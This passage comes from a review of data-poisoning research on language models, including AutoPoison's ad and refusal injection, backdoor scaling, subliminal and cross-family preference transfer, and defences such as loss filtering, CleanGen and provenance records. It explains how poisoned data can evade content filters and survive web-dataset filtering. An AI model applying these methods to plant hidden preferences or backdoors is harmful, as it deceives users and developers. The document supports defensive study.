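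After five passes through the data, larger models had learned the harmful compliance and the political slant significantly more than smaller ones. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma-2 family, however, the larger versions were less affected. When the researchers excluded Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours.

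Bowen's team tested the models during and immediately after the poisoned fine-tuning, so they measured how readily a model learns a behaviour, not how long it keeps it. They suggest that larger models may learn more from each example. They also suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models, which could explain the harmful compliance but not the political slant.

### What carries over to AutoPoison

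Most of this evidence concerns backdoors, whereas AutoPoison's behaviours need no trigger, so they are easier to notice in use. If a model names the brand in 5% of its answers, a developer who reads 100 answers has a better than 99% chance of seeing it, though a single mention of a restaurant might not seem suspicious.

The lack of a trigger also makes it doubtful that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The clean examples in AutoPoison's dataset answer the same kinds of request as the poisoned ones, but without the brand or the refusal, so they train the model against the poisoned behaviour. Clean examples don't do this to a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger. Adding more clean examples should therefore make AutoPoison's behaviour rarer, and 520 poisoned examples should have much less effect in a dataset of 520,000 than they had in AutoPoison's 52,000.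 None of the studies above tested this, but it fits Clarke's finding that clean data stopped strengthening the behaviour once the trigger was gone.

Several results concern behaviour without a trigger phrase, including the product preferences in Zhang's study and the harmful compliance and political slant in Bowen's. Most of these behaviours are narrower than AutoPoison's, because they apply only to a certain topic or kind of request. A question about two rival printer makers, for example, partly acts as a trigger, and little else in the training data is likely to contradict the poisoned examples on that topic.

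The closest match to content injection is in *PoisonForge* (2026), which reports tests on 12 instruction-tuned models. The poison taught each model to insert a chosen name or other detail when it performed a particular task. Ten poisoned examples produced the behaviour in 26.0% of cases on average when each example contained the detail once, and in 57.7% when each contained it five times. The gain from repetition supports the Zurich group's complaint that AutoPoison's advertisements named the brand too rarely. But the attack was confined to one task, which may be a big reason so few examples were needed.

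The newest evidence on whether such a preference lasts is less alarming than Zhang's. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company in each of three rival pairs reused from Zhang. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

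Pretraining at a poison ratio of 0.1% raised this figure by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Graf and colleagues used 20 held-out questions for each pair, so an increase of 2.6 points is hard to distinguish from zero. Larger models lost more of the planted preference, whereas in Hu's experiments larger models showed the backdoor more strongly after the same kind of training.

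Graf's results also give some idea of how the share of poisoned data affects an untriggered preference. In the largest model before instruction tuning, a poison ratio of 0.001% produced a shift of 11.2 points, and a hundred times as much poison produced a shift of only 19.0. After instruction tuning, the shifts were almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.6 points.

Zhang's team had found that product preferences persisted through preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different instruction data and numbers of comparisons, and neither tested which difference explains the disagreement.

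Both teams poisoned the pretraining data, whereas AutoPoison's examples enter at instruction tuning, so fewer stages of clean training would follow. The most likely stage is preference training, which would probably affect AutoPoison's two behaviours differently. People who compare answers for helpfulness have more reason to mark down a needless refusal than a good answer that mentions a restaurant in passing.

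The models these teams pretrained are all small by current standards. Hu and colleagues describe leading models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. They expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at that scale, but could not afford to test this. Commercial developers also increasingly train models on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this added stage on planted behaviour is unknown.

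Bowen's team came closer to the commercial systems of their time by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and both models scored close to the maximum for political slant. The team did not test a tiny share of poison or whether the slant would survive later training. The largest successful pretraining test remains Souly's, on a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text, roughly a fortieth of the smallest share at which the attack worked.

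## What filters and records of origin can do about poisoned data

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) urges developers to use trusted data sources. Wan and colleagues, also in 2023, called for research on how developers source, annotate and trace their data. Wan's team also tested discarding suspicious examples and stopping training early, two defences that don't require knowing where the data came from.

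### Filtering by loss and stopping early

The filter uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the response in a training example. Wan's team expected their poisoned examples, which had false labels or were hard to predict by design, to have high loss. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over data that included 100 dirty-label poisons, ranked all the examples by loss and discarded those with the highest loss first. Discarding 6.3% of the dataset removed half the poisons. A model retrained on the rest misclassified 35.2% of the test texts, compared with 92.8% without filtering, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

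The result depended on how long the model that measured the loss had trained. With a model that had not yet trained on the dataset, removing half the poisons meant discarding 22.4% of the data. After six passes over the dataset, the model had learned the poisons too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2%, slightly worse than discarding examples at random. A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset contains poison has no easy way to tell when the model is at the right stage.

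Early stopping worked because the model learned its ordinary tasks faster than the backdoor. After two passes through the data instead of ten, the attack succeeded on only 21.4% of test texts, but accuracy was 4.5% lower. When each training adjustment was a tenth of its usual size, the attack succeeded on 29.9% and accuracy was 8.0% lower. AutoPoison's models trained for only three passes, so early stopping would have little training to cut.

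Suppose the filter worked equally well on AutoPoison's dataset of 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned. It would discard 3,276 examples, 260 poisoned and 3,016 clean. The other 260 poisoned examples would remain and make up about 0.53% of the filtered dataset, down from 1%.

AutoPoison would probably do better than that against the filter, though neither team tested this. Its machine-written responses are fluent, and its attacker does not seek out examples with a high loss. In the 2023 fluency scores, refusals were slightly more predictable than clean responses, which supports this inference, but advertisements were slightly less predictable, which does not. Those scores also came from a different model. A model partly trained on the dataset might assign a high loss to the opening of a needless refusal, because nearly every other example answers the question.

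### Defences that work on the model

Later defences deal with the model, and each assumes that the defender has an extra resource. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a second "reference" model that the same attacker has not poisoned. As the suspect model writes, the defence compares the probabilities the two models give each token. If the suspect model's probability is at least 20 times the reference model's, the reference model chooses a replacement. For example, if the suspect model gave a brand name a probability of 40% and the reference model gave it 1%, the defence would reject the name because the ratio is 40.

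Li's team tested this defense on AutoPoison, and the attack's success rate fell from 20% to zero. The defense made generating text take about 1.3 times as long on average across five attacks. Plain fine-tuning on clean data also brought AutoPoison's success rate to zero, with no loss of quality on MT-Bench, which is direct evidence that later clean training can remove AutoPoison's advertising. Fine-tuning did little against three of the four other attacks, which use triggers, and one of them became more successful.

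CleanGen has a clearer advantage against the triggered attacks, which succeeded at most 3% of the time when it was used. It also worked when a different attacker had poisoned the reference model. However, many developers train on the same public datasets, so one poisoned dataset could affect both the reference model and the model being protected.

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) assume a defender who controls training and has 128 clean examples. The defender plants four harmless backdoors in the dataset, each in 1% of the examples, and the model learns to represent them in partly the same way as the attacker's backdoor. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the harmless triggers appear, which weakens the attacker's backdoor too. Kim and Lee tested eight combinations of trigger and behaviour, with 20% of the training data poisoned. In Llama-2-7B,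 the attacks succeeded 83.5% to 96.3% of the time without the defence and at most 3.7% with it.

The number of defensive triggers mattered a lot. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, four triggers almost eliminated the attacks, but with six the attacks succeeded 38.5% to 97.2% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure the success rate, so they would struggle to notice that they had chosen a bad number. The method also has no obvious use against AutoPoison, which has no trigger to merge with the defender's.

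Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither its training data nor any control over its training. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a method for this case that compares the model with the base model it was made from. The method looks for the kind of poison studied in *PoisonForge*, which makes a model insert chosen content when it performs a particular task. It finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then samples 90 answers per task from each model and raises an alarm if new wording recurs in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers.

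The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had succeeded, meaning that the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It flagged one of 30 clean models. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When Sun's team removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. AutoPoison's models would almost certainly be classified as clean too, because the brand appeared in only a few percent of their answers.

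### Poison that content checks miss

A simple word count would probably reveal AutoPoison's advertisements, since a restaurant's name in 520 answers would stand out against a comparable clean dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that such a count caught every example of an older attack that inserts a fixed trigger. Word counts are much less useful when the poisoned text doesn't mention the planted behaviour.

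This kind of poison builds on subliminal learning, which Clarke's team used to pass on a trait through lists of numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether it also works through ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects. One automatic judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a second found only about 2% of the rest unfaithful. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 paraphrases.

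The copy's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no stated preference. The effects were small for two other animals and not significant for a fifth. When the original sentences insulted the animal, the preference still rose by similar amounts, 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A person reading those paraphrases would expect them to lower the preference, if they had any effect.

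There is good evidence that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also usually required the same standing instructions in training and testing. In one case, a model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched and in 12.9% when the test had no instructions. Nief's team used small open models, whereas Gisler's used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to Gisler's result.

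Draganov's team modified the technique to work between different model families, where subliminal learning usually fails. A model with a hidden preference for a country, religion or politician wrote short answers to ordinary instructions, and other models trained on those answers acquired the preference. Even a filter given a full description of the attack, including its target, caught no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples. None of the filters in the main test did better, and they flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data.

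Rewriting every answer with another model more than halved the attack's success in GPT-4.1 Mini for three of the four targets, but did not help with the fourth. The team understates this in their summary by calling the reduction marginal. Asking the finished models directly about their favourite things also helped detect poisoning. A judge found something odd in all the tests of poisoned models, but also in 30% of the tests of clean ones. This method worked much less well when the preference had a trigger.

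These results come from an extreme case, because every example in the main datasets was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned ones. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly's team found that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and this contrast supports the view that clean data dilutes a behaviour with no trigger. An outsider who contributes 1% of a dataset would probably achieve little this way, so a supplier of the whole dataset is a more plausible attacker.

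Searching pretraining data for poison can fail too. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a model learned a secret sequence that was absent from its training corpus. The technique was meant to help dataset owners detect unauthorised training, but the paper acknowledges that it could also instil other knowledge.

### What a record of origin can establish

Even when text shows no sign of poisoning, a developer can check its data provenance, which is a record of where the data came from, how it was made and who has changed it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the model that wrote the data may work where content filters fail. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of both the dataset and the trained model.

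The basic tools for recording a file's origin are cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. A digital signature links the hash to whoever holds a certain key. Together they show that the file hasn't changed since the signer approved it. They don't show that the file was harmless when it was signed, so a dataset poisoned before then would still pass the check.

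The same limit applies to signed models. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype that ties a running model to a verified file, but acknowledges that this does not capture which data and training steps shaped the model. It proposes logging hashes of the datasets before training starts, so that nobody can change the record later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers proofs that a training run followed its stated rules. It describes such verification as hollow without credible claims about the data, and notes that some widely used datasets have ambiguous or missing records.

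In AutoPoison, the attacker discards the directive that produced each response, so neither the finished pair nor its hash contains any trace of it. A record that included the full prompt would expose the attack immediately, because the prompt contains an order to mention a restaurant. But an attacker is unlikely to submit an honest record, so it is useful only if someone else makes it, such as a platform that runs the oracle model and stores every prompt.

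Different kinds of data need different records:

| Data | Useful record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Address, collection date and hash of the page | Who wrote each part of the page |
| Answers from contractors or volunteers | Author, reviewer, tools used and later edits | False statements by the author |
| Machine-written answers | Model version, full prompt and filtering steps | A preference hidden in the model |
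| Downloaded models | Publisher's signature, training data and training steps | A publisher who planted the behaviour |

The last row covers the Zurich group's attack, in which a planted behaviour stayed dormant until the user compressed the model. A signature would confirm that the file came from its publisher, who in this case was the attacker.

The weakness of web records is clearest on pages that anyone can add to, because a record of the page's address correctly identifies the website but not the commenter. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on many websites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public web archive. When they replaced those comments with their own text, 71.9% of the insertions survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters used for Dolma 3, a recent dataset. Multiplying the three figures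 gives 0.13% of all crawled documents, about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3.

The 0.13% figure probably overestimates what an attacker could achieve. It is based on the assumption that an attacker could post on every page with comments, although many sites require an account or moderate comments. It is also a share of documents rather than of text, and the inserted comments averaged only 37.5 words. If the average page had 750 words, the poison would be about 0.0065% of the text. That would still be far above the share at which 250 documents planted a simple backdoor.

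### What official guidance and law ask for

Official guidance in 2025 recommended many of these records. In May, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad advised organisations to track the origin of their data, check its hashes and sign approved changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had suggested in March that dataset publishers release hashes for downloaders to check. This check would detect web page content swapped after a dataset's compiler had listed the page, but not AutoPoison's examples, because they are already in the dataset when its publisher computes the hash.

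The guidance is voluntary, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The official template covers the main datasets, the use of machine-written data and the web domains that supplied the most text. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires a high-level description of training data. These rules help copyright holders and the public see what kinds of material a company used. They do not require a record for each example, and a few hundred poisoned documents would not show up in such a summary.

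Some open projects disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Dolma 3 and its filtering tools, which allowed Graf's team to run their simulation. This openness can also help attackers, since Graf's team assume that an attacker can run public filters on a text before posting it. Commercial developers usually describe their data only in broad categories. Li and colleagues say this secrecy is one reason attackers can plant backdoors without users knowing.

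### Cost, scale and insiders

Detailed records are practical for instruction data but much less so for the web. One person who spent a minute on each of AutoPoison's 52,000 examples would finish in about 22 working weeks, but nobody could do the same for trillions of tokens. Accepting only text with a known author would also exclude a lot of data, because Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3. In 2023, Wan and colleagues called for ways to improve the quality of data without giving up much of its quantity.

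Insiders are a harder problem because an employee or trusted contractor may have the authority to approve data. If that person approves poisoned examples, the record will be complete and the signature valid, but the model will still learn the behaviour. The same is true if an outsider steals the person's credentials.

In such cases, records of origin are mainly useful after someone has discovered the attack. A developer who finds one suspicious advertisement can look up who submitted it, remove that contributor's other examples and identify every model trained on them. With AutoPoison, one poisoned example could lead the developer to the other 519.
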